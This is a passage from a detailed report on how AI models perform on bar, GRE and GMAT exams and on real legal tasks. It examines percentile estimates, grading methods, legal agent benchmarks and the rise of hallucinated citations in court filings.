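The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, while the table gives the 45th. The 48th is probably left over from an earlier draft, whose abstract put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile of first-timers and the 48th of those who passed. In that draft, Martínez (2023) estimated the standard deviation from Illinois data, which he later replaced with the New York estimate. With the same mean, a standard deviation of about 31 reproduces both earlier figures.

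The estimates rest on several assumptions:

- Scores follow a bell curve.
- First-timers average the same on the written half as on the MBE. Martínez thinks this slightly favours GPT-4.
- New York's pass rate can be combined with a national mean, although its candidates may be better or worse than average.
- For the separate halves, first-timers' scores are as spread out as those of all July candidates.
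- Everyone who passed did so at the first attempt. Many lawyers passed later, probably with lower scores on average, and including them would raise GPT-4's rank.
- The pass mark is 270 overall, and nobody passes with less than 135 on either half.

The last assumption does not describe the exam accurately, since a candidate who scores 130 on the written half and 150 on the MBE passes with 280. Martínez acknowledges this but expects the errors in the two halves to balance out.

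The pass mark affects the result considerably. With a mark of 260, as in Minnesota, the same calculation puts GPT-4 at about the 51st percentile of those who passed. The written estimate is even more sensitive, because GPT-4's 140 is only five points above the cut. Lowering the cut from 135 to 130 raises GPT-4 from the 15th percentile to about the 25th. Both estimates support the claim that GPT-4 wrote worse than most new lawyers, but the exact figure of 15 does not deserve much weight.

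### Repeating the MBE with different prompts

Martínez also bought the NCBE questions and gave GPT-4 the MBE again. He used the same two prompts but added two more temperatures and ran each combination five times instead of three, for 50 runs in total. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt had a significant effect, and the averages for the ten combinations all fell between 75.0% and 76.6%.

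But the two original prompts were fairly similar, so Martínez also compared two conditions that differed more. In one, he asked GPT-4 to answer the question without mentioning the bar exam or specifying a format. In the other, he used the best settings from the repeat test and added several sample MBE questions with answers and explanations. GPT-4 averaged 70.9% with the minimal prompt and 79.5% with the detailed one, a difference of about 17 questions on a 200-question paper. The conditions differed in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the worked examples.

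Martínez estimated the scaled MBE scores at about 150 and 164, the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-timers. If the written score stays at 140, the totals are 290 and 304, or roughly the 53rd and 68th percentiles on the same bell curve. GPT-4 passes either way, but the prompt alone could move its overall rank by about 15 percentile points, more than twice the difference between ranking it against all July candidates and against first-timers only.

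### How the authors marked the essays

The written score is harder to check. Official graders use detailed guidelines for each question, which set out the issues an answer should raise and the analysis the drafters had in mind. Katz and colleagues don't report using such guidelines. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" written by real candidates in Maryland. Maryland's examiners say only that these answers came from people who passed and are neither average nor necessarily perfect. Without their marks, it is hard to tell what mark a similar answer by GPT-4 should get.

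Martínez also objects that the two markers, though experts in law, report no training in bar exam grading. Official graders first mark a set of 30 essays of varying quality without knowing who wrote them, and compare their marks until they agree on what earns a 4 or a 5. The two markers didn't do this, and they knew they were marking a model's work.

Katz and colleagues accept in the original paper that judgements of essays vary, but report that other lawyers who marked blinded samples of the answers gave marks as high as theirs or higher. They don't say how many lawyers or answers this involved. Given these checks and the Maryland answers, they think it unlikely that their marks are wrong by enough to turn the pass into a fail, and they invite readers to judge the answers for themselves.

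"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" is probably right that GPT-4 passed, and Martínez agrees that the marks would have to be wildly inaccurate to overturn that result. GPT-4 scored 298 points, so it could lose 28 and still reach a passing score of 270. Under the paper's conversion from marks to points, GPT-4 would fail only if its average written mark dropped from 4.2 to below 3.4.

The percentile is much more sensitive to grading differences than the pass is. Martínez estimates that a written score nine points lower would move GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th on that half of the exam. Nine points is about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale, and two careful graders could easily differ by that much. The evidence therefore supports a pass for GPT-4 in 2023, but not a precise rank for its writing.

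### Newer models on multiple-choice papers

Models from 2025 and 2026 do much better than GPT-4 on the MBE. In March 2026, the legal research company Descrybe tested ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on NCBE's full practice exam, apparently the same one that Katz and colleagues used. LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) reports that they missed between 13 and 23 of the 200 questions, while GPT-4 had missed about 49. Descrybe's own product got all 200 right. The company ran the test to promote that product, though it had no reason to inflate its rivals' scores. The exam had been on sale since 2021, so some models' training data may have included the questions.

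*ARGUS* (2026), a study of ways to look up legal documents, was done by researchers who were not selling a bar exam product. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 100 or 101 of 117 MBE questions correctly (about 86%), depending on how the software found supporting passages, though this was a different and smaller set of questions.

Small models can still do badly. In *L-MARS* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model from OpenAI, got 55.2% of 594 bar questions right. With web search, it got four more questions right using one search service and five fewer using another. *L-MARS* attributes this small effect to the questions mostly testing the ability to apply a rule to a set of facts rather than to find current information.

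Looking things up helped far more on the Japanese bar exam. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a fairly small open model that passed the multiple-choice section for 2024, 2025 and 2026, with 129, 120 and 130 points. Retrieving relevant legal texts added 17 to 25 points per exam, more than any other technique tested. Results on individual statements may explain this gain. Retrieval gave about 87% of the benefit of handing the model exactly the right articles of law, and most of the remaining errors were errors of reasoning.

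Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, had already reported a model that passed with the original question format and scoring rules. Shin credits a step in which the model checks its own answers, but XLaw-JP-27B's developers list self-verification among the things that didn't work. Shin's "pass" may cover only the multiple-choice part of the exam. *JBE-QA* (2025) explains that the Japanese exam also has an essay test, and the format Shin describes, in which candidates judge several statements together, belongs to the multiple-choice part.

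### Newer models on written papers

Models compare less well with humans on written exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on Indian law exams. On the objective papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average of the top human scorers by 14 to 25 points on the three exams for which the paper highlights the margin. Five graders also marked written answers by the model and by a human for the exam that qualifies advocates to file cases in India's Supreme Court. All five gave the human a higher total over the three papers that didn't involve drafting, by margins ranging from 9 points (224.5 to 215.5) to 50 (244 to 194).

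Examiners from the Bar Council in Thailand marked essays by eight models and 42 students for *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026). The pass mark was 15 out of 30. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20, GPT-5.4 Pro got 16, and the other five got between 8 and 12. The paper counts only two models as passing, but its marks show that three did, which would be 37.5% of the models, compared with 35.7% of the students. The best models wrote as well as strong students, while others that score well on general benchmarks failed.

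This comparison is better than the 2023 one in one important way, because the same body of examiners marked the models and the people. But it is small, with only three questions in a session, so a few points from one examiner could change a model's result.

Results from American law school exams suggest that progress on written answers may have slowed. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got grades from A+ to B+ on eight exams. The same group of professors had given OpenAI's o3 grades from A+ to B a year earlier, and they judged GPT-5.5 to be not noticeably better and perhaps worse. A modest improvement would be hard to detect with so few exams and grades already near the top of the scale.

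Language models could mark written answers more cheaply, but a 2025 study of the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, whose title begins *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, concludes that models alone can't reliably grade legal reasoning or judgment writing.

Full UBE results for newer models are scarce. LLM Stats, a benchmark tracker, lists only GPT-4 under *Uniform Bar Exam*, with a score of 0.900. This appears to be the disputed percentile rather than the share of available points, since 298 out of 400 would be 0.745.

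### What the NextGen exam changes

The UBE's successor, the NextGen UBE, may make some of these problems easier to avoid. According to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), 2,640 people took the new exam when it was first given in July 2026. The old exam is still much more common. In September, NCBE (2026) reported that 44 jurisdictions gave the MBE to 44,472 candidates in July.

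The NextGen UBE lasts nine hours instead of 12 and gives candidates a single score between 500 and 750, with no separate multiple-choice and written scores. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability* gives pass marks of 610 to 620 for most jurisdictions. NCBE warns against comparing these numbers with old UBE scores, so GPT-4's 298 has no direct equivalent. A single score would also have hidden that GPT-4 was much stronger on multiple choice than on writing.

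NCBE now supplies uniform grading rubrics to all jurisdictions. According to *The NextGen Bar Exam Is Here*, by the bar preparation company Themis, NCBE also trains the graders, and two of them mark each written response. A researcher who could use the same rubrics and graders would answer most of Martínez's objections to the 2023 marking.

NCBE also reports the percentage of candidates who scored lower, both nationally and within each jurisdiction, so researchers will no longer need an old Illinois chart to estimate a percentile. They will still need to name the sitting they used, because NCBE cautions that these percentages depend on who took the exam and shouldn't be compared between sittings. The share of repeat takers matters as much as before. It was about 24% among July 2026 MBE candidates.

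The main obstacle is access to the questions. Katz and colleagues could download the July 2022 essays and performance tasks from state bar websites, but NCBE is not releasing the written questions from July 2026. Outside researchers can test models on its sample questions, but these won't come with marks from candidates who answered them under exam conditions.

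## What a bar exam pass says about legal work

A bar exam tests only part of a lawyer's work. Examiners and employers accept that because people who pass can usually learn the rest, or have already begun to. GPT-4's pass in 2023 raised the question of whether the same is true of a model. There is now enough evidence from actual legal tasks to partly answer it.

### The construct validity argument

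In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a March 2023 post on their blog AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a bar exam pass isn't good evidence that GPT-4 can do legal work. They suspected that GPT-4 had seen some exam questions in training, but their larger objection holds even if it hadn't.

An exam tests a few skills and relies on people having learned others alongside them. A law graduate who can state the exceptions to the hearsay rule has usually also learned to read a long contract, check whether a case is still good law and admit when they don't know something. The exam tests little of this directly, but it works because people learn these skills during the same years of study as the knowledge it tests.

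Even if a model's training text didn't include a particular exam question, it probably included many similar ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the model can answer with much shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. A model may therefore have the knowledge to score 298 on the bar exam but differ greatly from a person with the same score in what else it can do.

The dispute is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the intended ability in those who take it. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for people lack it when a chatbot takes them. They expected a model to struggle with a new technology or court decision because it would have few similar texts to draw on. They also considered the bar exam an especially poor choice because it overemphasizes subject knowledge, which language models are best at.

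Martínez points out that the UBE covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, so a good score doesn't show that someone knows the law they would have to apply. He adds that legal work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. He also notes that people take the exam without books, while a model has absorbed so much text that it is in effect taking an open-book exam.

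### Replies to the argument

Martínez's two doubts also apply to human candidates, so they aren't reasons to think a pass means less for a model than for a person. The construct validity argument is that a pass does mean less for a model, but this is less convincing for some parts of the exam than for others.

The performance test is the best example, because it uses the law of a fictional jurisdiction, which a model can't have memorised. GPT-4 did as well on it as on the essays, though the researchers had split the test's two tasks into smaller steps.

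Exam scores might be useful for comparing models with each other, even if they are a poor way to compare a model with a person. If models with higher scores also do better legal work, a law firm can use the scores to choose between two models.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the idea of ChatGPT replacing professionals "remains far-fetched" and called for studies of professionals using AI in their jobs. Researchers have since run several, mostly with law students.

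### Law school finals

Law school finals are also exams, but they consist largely of long written answers, and professors can grade a model on the same curve as their students. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) summarises an early test at the University of Minnesota, in which professors graded ChatGPT's answers blind and gave it an average of about C+. ChatGPT stated many legal rules correctly but often missed key issues or applied the law without enough depth, which is close to what the construct validity argument predicts.

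The weakness didn't last. In spring 2025, professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 eight of their finals. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) lists the grades as three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4 Turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D. The professors planned to make the next round "truly" blind, so in 2025 they probably knew which answers were o3's. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 did about as well as o3 had.

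o3 got its lowest grade in administrative law, because it didn't know that the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a central case on when courts should defer to government agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted trouble with new decisions. But this one is easy to fix by giving the model the new case, and a lawyer who had stopped reading at the same date would have made the same mistake. In another subject, the professors gave o3 all 70,000 words of the class notes, and it did slightly worse than without them. That was a single trial, but legal work often involves far more reading than an exam question does.

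Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes a study in which 16 law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that contracts students might ask. They then judged nearly 3,000 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of the professors' answers. The researchers had matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so length doesn't explain the preference. The result is strong evidence that models can also do well on questions without a fixed answer. However, explaining contract law to a student is different from advising a client when the facts are incomplete.

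### Law students working with AI

Early trials with GPT-4 partly supported Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) had students take law exams with and without GPT-4. It improved their results on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the work blind. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently, with the weakest students gaining most. GPT-4's below-median writing on the bar exam was therefore a better guide to its usefulness than its total score.

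Newer tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, and Vincent AI, a research tool that looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. The participants were 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations. The six tasks, which the researchers developed with working lawyers, included an email to a client, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

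LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that, on four of the six tasks, o1-preview improved the quality of the work by about 10% to 28% and Vincent by 8% to 15%. Students also finished five of the six tasks faster, saving 12% to 28% of their time with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent. Neither tool improved the quality of work on the one transactional task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

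Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks, but the evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations (invented facts or sources) and work done with Vincent contained three, out of roughly 250 pieces each. An earlier summary of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using Vincent had about as many hallucinations as students using no AI.

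In these results, the models rank in the same order on exams and legal work. GPT-4 wrote mediocre exam essays and did little to improve the quality of students' legal work. The reasoning models that followed did better on both.

The benefit also depends on who uses the tool. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a later trial in which about 100 law students combined legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised the resulting memo. Students who used AI for the first step did it faster and 50% to 70% better than the others. They also did better on the second step, which everyone did without AI. The researchers suggest that these students had a stronger analysis to build on, so their own reasoning hadn't necessarily improved. When everyone used AI to revise the memo in the last step, weaker drafts often got better but some of the stronger ones got worse.

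All of these trials used students. A lawyer with 20 years' experience might gain less, or might be better at spotting the tool's mistakes.

### Models doing whole legal tasks

The difference between exam results and work results is clearest when a model has to finish a piece of work on its own. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. In a typical task, the model receives a folder of contracts from a company that is up for sale and has to write a report on which contracts the sale would affect. Experts wrote criteria for each task, covering the facts, conclusions and citations that the finished document needs.

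On the Legal Agent Benchmark, a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed the most tasks, 7.1%. GPT-5.5, which was getting A+s in Maryland that same spring, passed 2.1%.

Part of that contrast comes from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has 30 criteria and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting them all is

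$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

So a model can do nearly everything right and still fail four tasks in five. Scores also depend on how difficult the tasks are. A month earlier, Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026) quoted a score of 91.7% for GPT-5.5 on an earlier Harvey benchmark, with perfect marks on 43% of tasks.

Two specialist model-testing companies have since run newer models on Harvey's 120 private tasks. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the best result, from 19 November, is by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which passed 27.1% of tasks and met 96.3% of the criteria. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the leader is OpenAI's legal model, Astra for Law 6.2, which passed 20.8% of tasks and met 94.4% of the criteria. Artificial Analysis also fails any document containing a hallucination that would mislead the reader on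 a substantive point.

| Model | Criteria met (Artificial Analysis) | Serious hallucinations per task | Tasks passed (Artificial Analysis) | Tasks passed (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.8% | 0.74 | 9.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% | 5.0% |

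The companies used different judges and settings, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable. But the hallucination check probably explains much of why GPT-6.2 Astra is first of the five models in one ranking and fourth in the other. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models, does badly in both. At this level, general ability is a poor guide to which model will do the best legal work, and bar exam scores above 90% do little to distinguish the models.

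The pass rates may not show how far models are behind lawyers. None of the rankings includes a human lawyer, and a busy junior associate might well miss one criterion in 30 too. Language models also do the marking. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet. Because one such criterion makes a whole task impossible to pass, these criteria may have lowered the earlier scores.

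In Harvey's records of the models' work, models that checked their draft and then changed it passed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, a large difference given that the best model passed 7.1%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests one way the work differs from the bar exam, where GPT-4 wrote its answers without this kind of revision.

### Invented citations

A multiple-choice exam can't show whether a model makes up its sources, and in court a made-up authority can be worse than none. When Katz and colleagues asked GPT-4 to cite an authority, they still scored only the answer letter it chose.

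In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case is in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so the database leaves out filings that nobody caught.

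The count rose from 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 eleven months later (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. A licence therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will check a citation either.

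The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by 23 November. He largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. AI use was growing over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

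Late reporting probably explains some of the fall. By the quarterly figures, 944 cases date from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin seems to have added many older cases since then. The counts for recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way. Law360 Canada separately counted seven Canadian decisions flagging fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, which is a rate of about 125 a year. That count ends too early to show whether Canada had a similar decline.

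Looking up sources reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2025) reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that retrieve documents, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those rates are for older tools, and the best models in Artificial Analysis's test now make about three serious errors of this kind per hundred tasks.

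Other mistakes are harder to catch. Hicks describes tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to concede, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citation checker can confirm that a case exists, but only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice a needless concession. The bar exam's short, self-contained questions give a model few chances to make such mistakes.

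## Graduate admission exams: the GRE, the GMAT and POSCOMP

Researchers have tested chatbots in some detail on three exams that universities use to compare applicants. The GRE (Graduate Record Examination) is a general test for graduate programmes, the GMAT (Graduate Management Admission Test) is for business schools, and POSCOMP is for graduate computing courses in Brazil. Most of their questions have fixed answers, which avoids the marking disputes over GPT-4's bar exam essays. On the GRE in 2023, Bing Chat scored far below GPT-4 and even below ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, although it ran on a version of GPT-4.

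### The GRE in OpenAI's table

OpenAI reported these GRE scores in March 2023, with estimated percentiles in brackets.

| Section | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without images | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative (130 to 170) | 147 (25th) | 157 (62nd) | 163 (80th) |
| Verbal (130 to 170) | 154 (63rd) | 165 (96th) | 169 (99th) |
| Writing (0 to 6) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |

The quantitative and verbal sections had 40 questions each. OpenAI turned the share of right answers, *a*, into a scaled score *S* with what it describes as the official formula:

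$$S = 130 + 40a$$

On a 40-question section, each right answer is therefore worth one point. GPT-4 got 33 quantitative questions right with images, for a score of 163, and 27 without them, for a score of 157. GPT-3.5 got 17 right, for a score of 147. Unlike the conversion for the bar exam's multiple-choice half, this formula doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the test, so the scaled scores and percentiles are approximate.

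Images may not account for all six of the extra right answers. OpenAI's software also picked out the answer letter differently in the two runs. GPT-4 also did better in the run with images on the verbal section, with 39 right answers against 36, although that section tests vocabulary and reading. Chance or this mismatch probably explains the verbal difference, and either could have contributed to the quantitative one. (By the formula, 36 right answers earn 166 points. The table shows 165, GPT-4's score without the questions that OpenAI had found in the training data.)

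The GRE writing section consists of two essays, one on a general issue and one assessing an argument. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 4, but a single attempt by each is weak evidence that GPT-4 wrote no better. GPT-4 did clearly better on the bar exam essays, though those also test legal knowledge, which may be what improved most.

Anthropic reported in July 2023 that Claude 2 scored above the 90th percentile in GRE reading and writing, and about as well as the median applicant in quantitative reasoning. Its writing percentile was far higher than GPT-4's, but the comparison isn't fair because each company arranged its own marking.

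### Three chatbots on GRE practice questions

Abu-Haifa and Ababneh (2023) tested Bing Chat, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on official GRE practice questions. They used 137 quantitative and 157 verbal questions, more than three times as many of each as OpenAI used, plus 37 questions with images.

| Questions | Bing Chat | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative (137) | 67 (49%) | 79 (58%) | 114 (83%) |
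| Verbal (157) | 103 (66%) | 112 (71%) | 137 (87%) |
| With images (37) | 11 (30%) | 4 (11%) | 16 (43%) |

The paper's table gives ChatGPT's quantitative total as 97 correct answers, but the rows for the separate skills add up to 79, so the digits appear to have been swapped. A total of 97 would put ChatGPT 17 correct answers behind GPT-4 instead of 35, and 30 ahead of Bing Chat instead of 12.

GPT-4's quantitative result is close to the 82.5% it got with images in OpenAI's test. ChatGPT scored 58% on the quantitative questions and 71% on the verbal ones, much higher than OpenAI's figures of 42.5% and 60% for GPT-3.5. The practice questions may have been easier than OpenAI's exam, or some may have been in the training data. Either way, applying OpenAI's formula to these totals wouldn't give a reliable GRE score.

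Some GRE questions require several answers. A verbal question may have three blanks to fill, and a quantitative one may ask for every option that applies. Abu-Haifa and Ababneh gave a chatbot the mark only if all its answers to a question were right, as the real exam does. Like the criteria on Harvey's legal tasks, this marking can make one chatbot look much better than another when the underlying difference is modest. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of filling each blank correctly, independently of the others, its chance of getting all three right is about 73%. With an 80% chance on each blank, the figure is 51%, so a difference of 10 percentage points per blank becomes 22 points per question. Guessing is also nearly useless under this marking, because with three options for each of three blanks, a guesser gets the mark once in 27 tries on average, compared with once in five on an ordinary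 question with five options.

GPT-4 got 16 of the image questions right when the researchers gave it a link to each image, and 12 when they uploaded the images directly. The difference could easily be chance, but both results are far below its scores on the other questions. ChatGPT couldn't take images, which explains why Bing Chat beat it only on the image questions. ChatGPT's four right answers probably came from guesses or from clues in the text.

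The GRE has no pass mark, although Abu-Haifa and Ababneh write about the chatbots "passing" it. Each graduate programme decides what scores to accept. A quantitative score like Bing Chat's might lead an engineering department to reject an applicant but matter little to a literature department.

### Asking a chatbot to recheck its answer

In a second trial, Abu-Haifa and Ababneh asked the chatbots to check their own answers. On the 137 main quantitative questions, the three chatbots had given 151 wrong answers: 70 by Bing Chat, 58 by ChatGPT and 23 by GPT-4. They corrected none of these. ChatGPT replaced three right answers with wrong ones and GPT-4 replaced two, which would leave them with 76 and 112 right answers.

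These results also mean that the check did not help find mistakes. If GPT-4 repeated all 23 of its wrong answers, it confirmed 135 answers in total, of which 112 (83%) were right. That is the same percentage as before the check, so an answer GPT-4 had confirmed was no more likely to be right than an unchecked one.

A request to recheck gives the model no new information about the problem. The model generates its reply from the conversation so far, which includes its own wrong solution, so it may continue with the same reasoning. The request could also suggest that the answer is wrong, which might explain why the chatbots changed some right answers.

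Asking the question again in a new conversation is different because the first answer is no longer in the conversation. GPT-4's answers to the cubic equation in the first section varied between conversations. Asking the 151 wrongly answered questions again in new conversations would almost certainly have produced a few correct answers. A user could then compare the answers and treat any disagreement as a warning.

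The finding applies to the chatbots of 2023. Models such as o1 and its successors have learned in training to check a draft before presenting it as their answer, and can do so by trying a second method or testing a result.

### Why Bing Chat scored below GPT-4

ChatGPT beat Bing Chat by 12 quantitative and nine verbal questions, and chance could explain much of that difference. GPT-4 beat Bing Chat by 47 quantitative and 34 verbal questions, a gap too large for chance to explain. The main puzzle is why Bing Chat did so much worse than GPT-4 when both products run the same family of model.

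Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote in August that Bing Chat outperformed plain GPT-4 "according to our measurements". He explained that Bing combined the model with retrieval, using several model calls and searches for a reply. He didn't say what Microsoft had measured. If it tested the kind of question people type into a search engine, Bing Chat could have been better at those and still worse at the GRE.

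Search is therefore one possible cause. A GRE question normally contains everything a candidate needs, so web pages about triangles or vocabulary add little. They also lengthen the prompt, and the model may follow a page about a similar problem instead of solving the one it was given. Search could also have raised the score by finding the practice questions with their solutions, but Bing Chat's results suggest this seldom happened.

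Bing Chat's scores may also have depended on its conversation mode, which could be Creative, Balanced or Precise. When Aaron Mok of Business Insider asked the chatbot about the modes, it described Precise answers as "factual and concise" and Creative ones as "original and imaginative". In September 2023, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Microsoft had improved the answers in Precise mode, which still used GPT-4. Tests in August and October could therefore have produced different scores even in the same mode. The report confirms the model only for Precise mode, so Bing Chat may sometimes have used a different model in the other two.

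The length of the answers could have separately affected Bing Chat's results. NewsLab, which compared the chatbots in 2023, found that Balanced mode gave shorter answers and Creative mode longer ones. A short answer leaves less room for the intermediate steps that helped models of that period with maths. If short answers were the main reason Bing Chat did worse than GPT-4, it should have been further behind on the quantitative questions than on the verbal ones. The evidence for a special weakness in maths is thin. Bing Chat was 34 percentage points behind GPT-4 on the quantitative set and 22 on the verbal set, but it made about three times as many mistakes as GPT-4 on both (70 against 23 on the quantitative set, and 54 against 20 on the verbal).

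Microsoft's hidden instructions are harder to assess because users couldn't see them. They may have told the model to search first or to keep its replies brief. If so, they would be the reason for the other two explanations rather than a separate one.

Abu-Haifa and Ababneh can't separate these causes, because their comparison of Bing Chat with GPT-4 changes the search, instructions, settings and possibly the model version at once. They also don't report which mode they used or when they ran the test. Their study does show that knowing the model behind a chatbot isn't enough to predict its exam score.

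A better experiment would have put the same questions to Bing Chat in all three modes, with and without a request to show its working. The researchers could also have pasted Bing's search results into GPT-4's prompt. If GPT-4's score had then fallen towards 49%, search would probably have explained Bing Chat's lower score. If Bing Chat's score had risen towards 83% when it showed its working, the likely cause would have been its short answers. Nobody can run this experiment now because Microsoft has replaced the 2023 version of Bing Chat.

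### The GMAT

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the GMAT*, Ashrafimoghari, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) tested seven models on three official practice exams. Each exam has 31 quantitative and 36 verbal questions, so each model answered 201 in total. The researchers used zero-shot prompts and opened a new chat for every question. They left out the essay and the integrated reasoning section, which don't count towards the total score of 200 to 800.

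| Model | Quantitative | Verbal | Overall | Candidates who scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.2% | 94.4% | 85.1% | about 99% |
| GPT-4 | 64.5% | 82.4% | 74.1% | 94% |
| Claude 2.1 | 61.3% | 81.5% | 72.1% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Bard) | 68.8% | 72.2% | 70.6% | 83% |
| Claude 2 | 46.2% | 72.2% | 60.2% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.8% | 61.1% | 57.7% | 37% |
| PaLM 2 (Bard) | 44.1% | 56.5% | 50.7% | 12% |

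The reference group is the 282,098 people who took the GMAT from 2020 to 2022. The paper gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall score as 57.71%, 58.21% and 56.72% in different places. The correct figure is 57.71%, because the results by section and by exam both add up to 116 right answers out of 201.

GPT-4 scored at the 94th percentile and GPT-3.5 Turbo at the 37th, a difference of 33 correct answers. Bard's Gemini Pro version, tested from December 2023, answered 40 more questions correctly than its PaLM 2 version, tested between July and October, and Bard rose from the 12th percentile to the 83rd.

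The GMAT is adaptive, so the difficulty of each question depends on how the candidate has done so far. The better models therefore probably got harder questions. This makes it misleading to compare the models by their percentages of right answers, since 74% on a hard set can be a better result than 80% on an easy one. The total score, in the last column, allows for difficulty and is the better guide to how the models rank.

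Even so, three exams is a small sample. Gemini Pro scored 58% on the first, 78% on the second and 76% on the third, a difference of 13 questions between its worst and best results. The first two exams were free and the third was only for paying customers. The models did about equally well on the free and paid exams, so there is no sign that they had memorised the free ones.

The models did best on reading comprehension, where GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 made no mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo also got 96% on critical reasoning, which asks candidates to analyse short arguments. One such argument is that trucks with three trailers have fewer accidents, so a country should use more of them to reduce road deaths. Asked what most weakens this argument, GPT-4 Turbo correctly chose the fact that companies had so far used these trucks only on quiet stretches of road.

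All seven models did worst, or close to it, on data sufficiency questions, which ask whether the given facts are enough to solve a problem rather than asking for the solution. GPT-4 Turbo got 61% of them right, GPT-4 56% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 39%. On ordinary maths problems, GPT-4 Turbo got 85%. With five options per question, the correction for guessing from the first section means that GPT-4 Turbo's 61% corresponds to knowing about half the answers.

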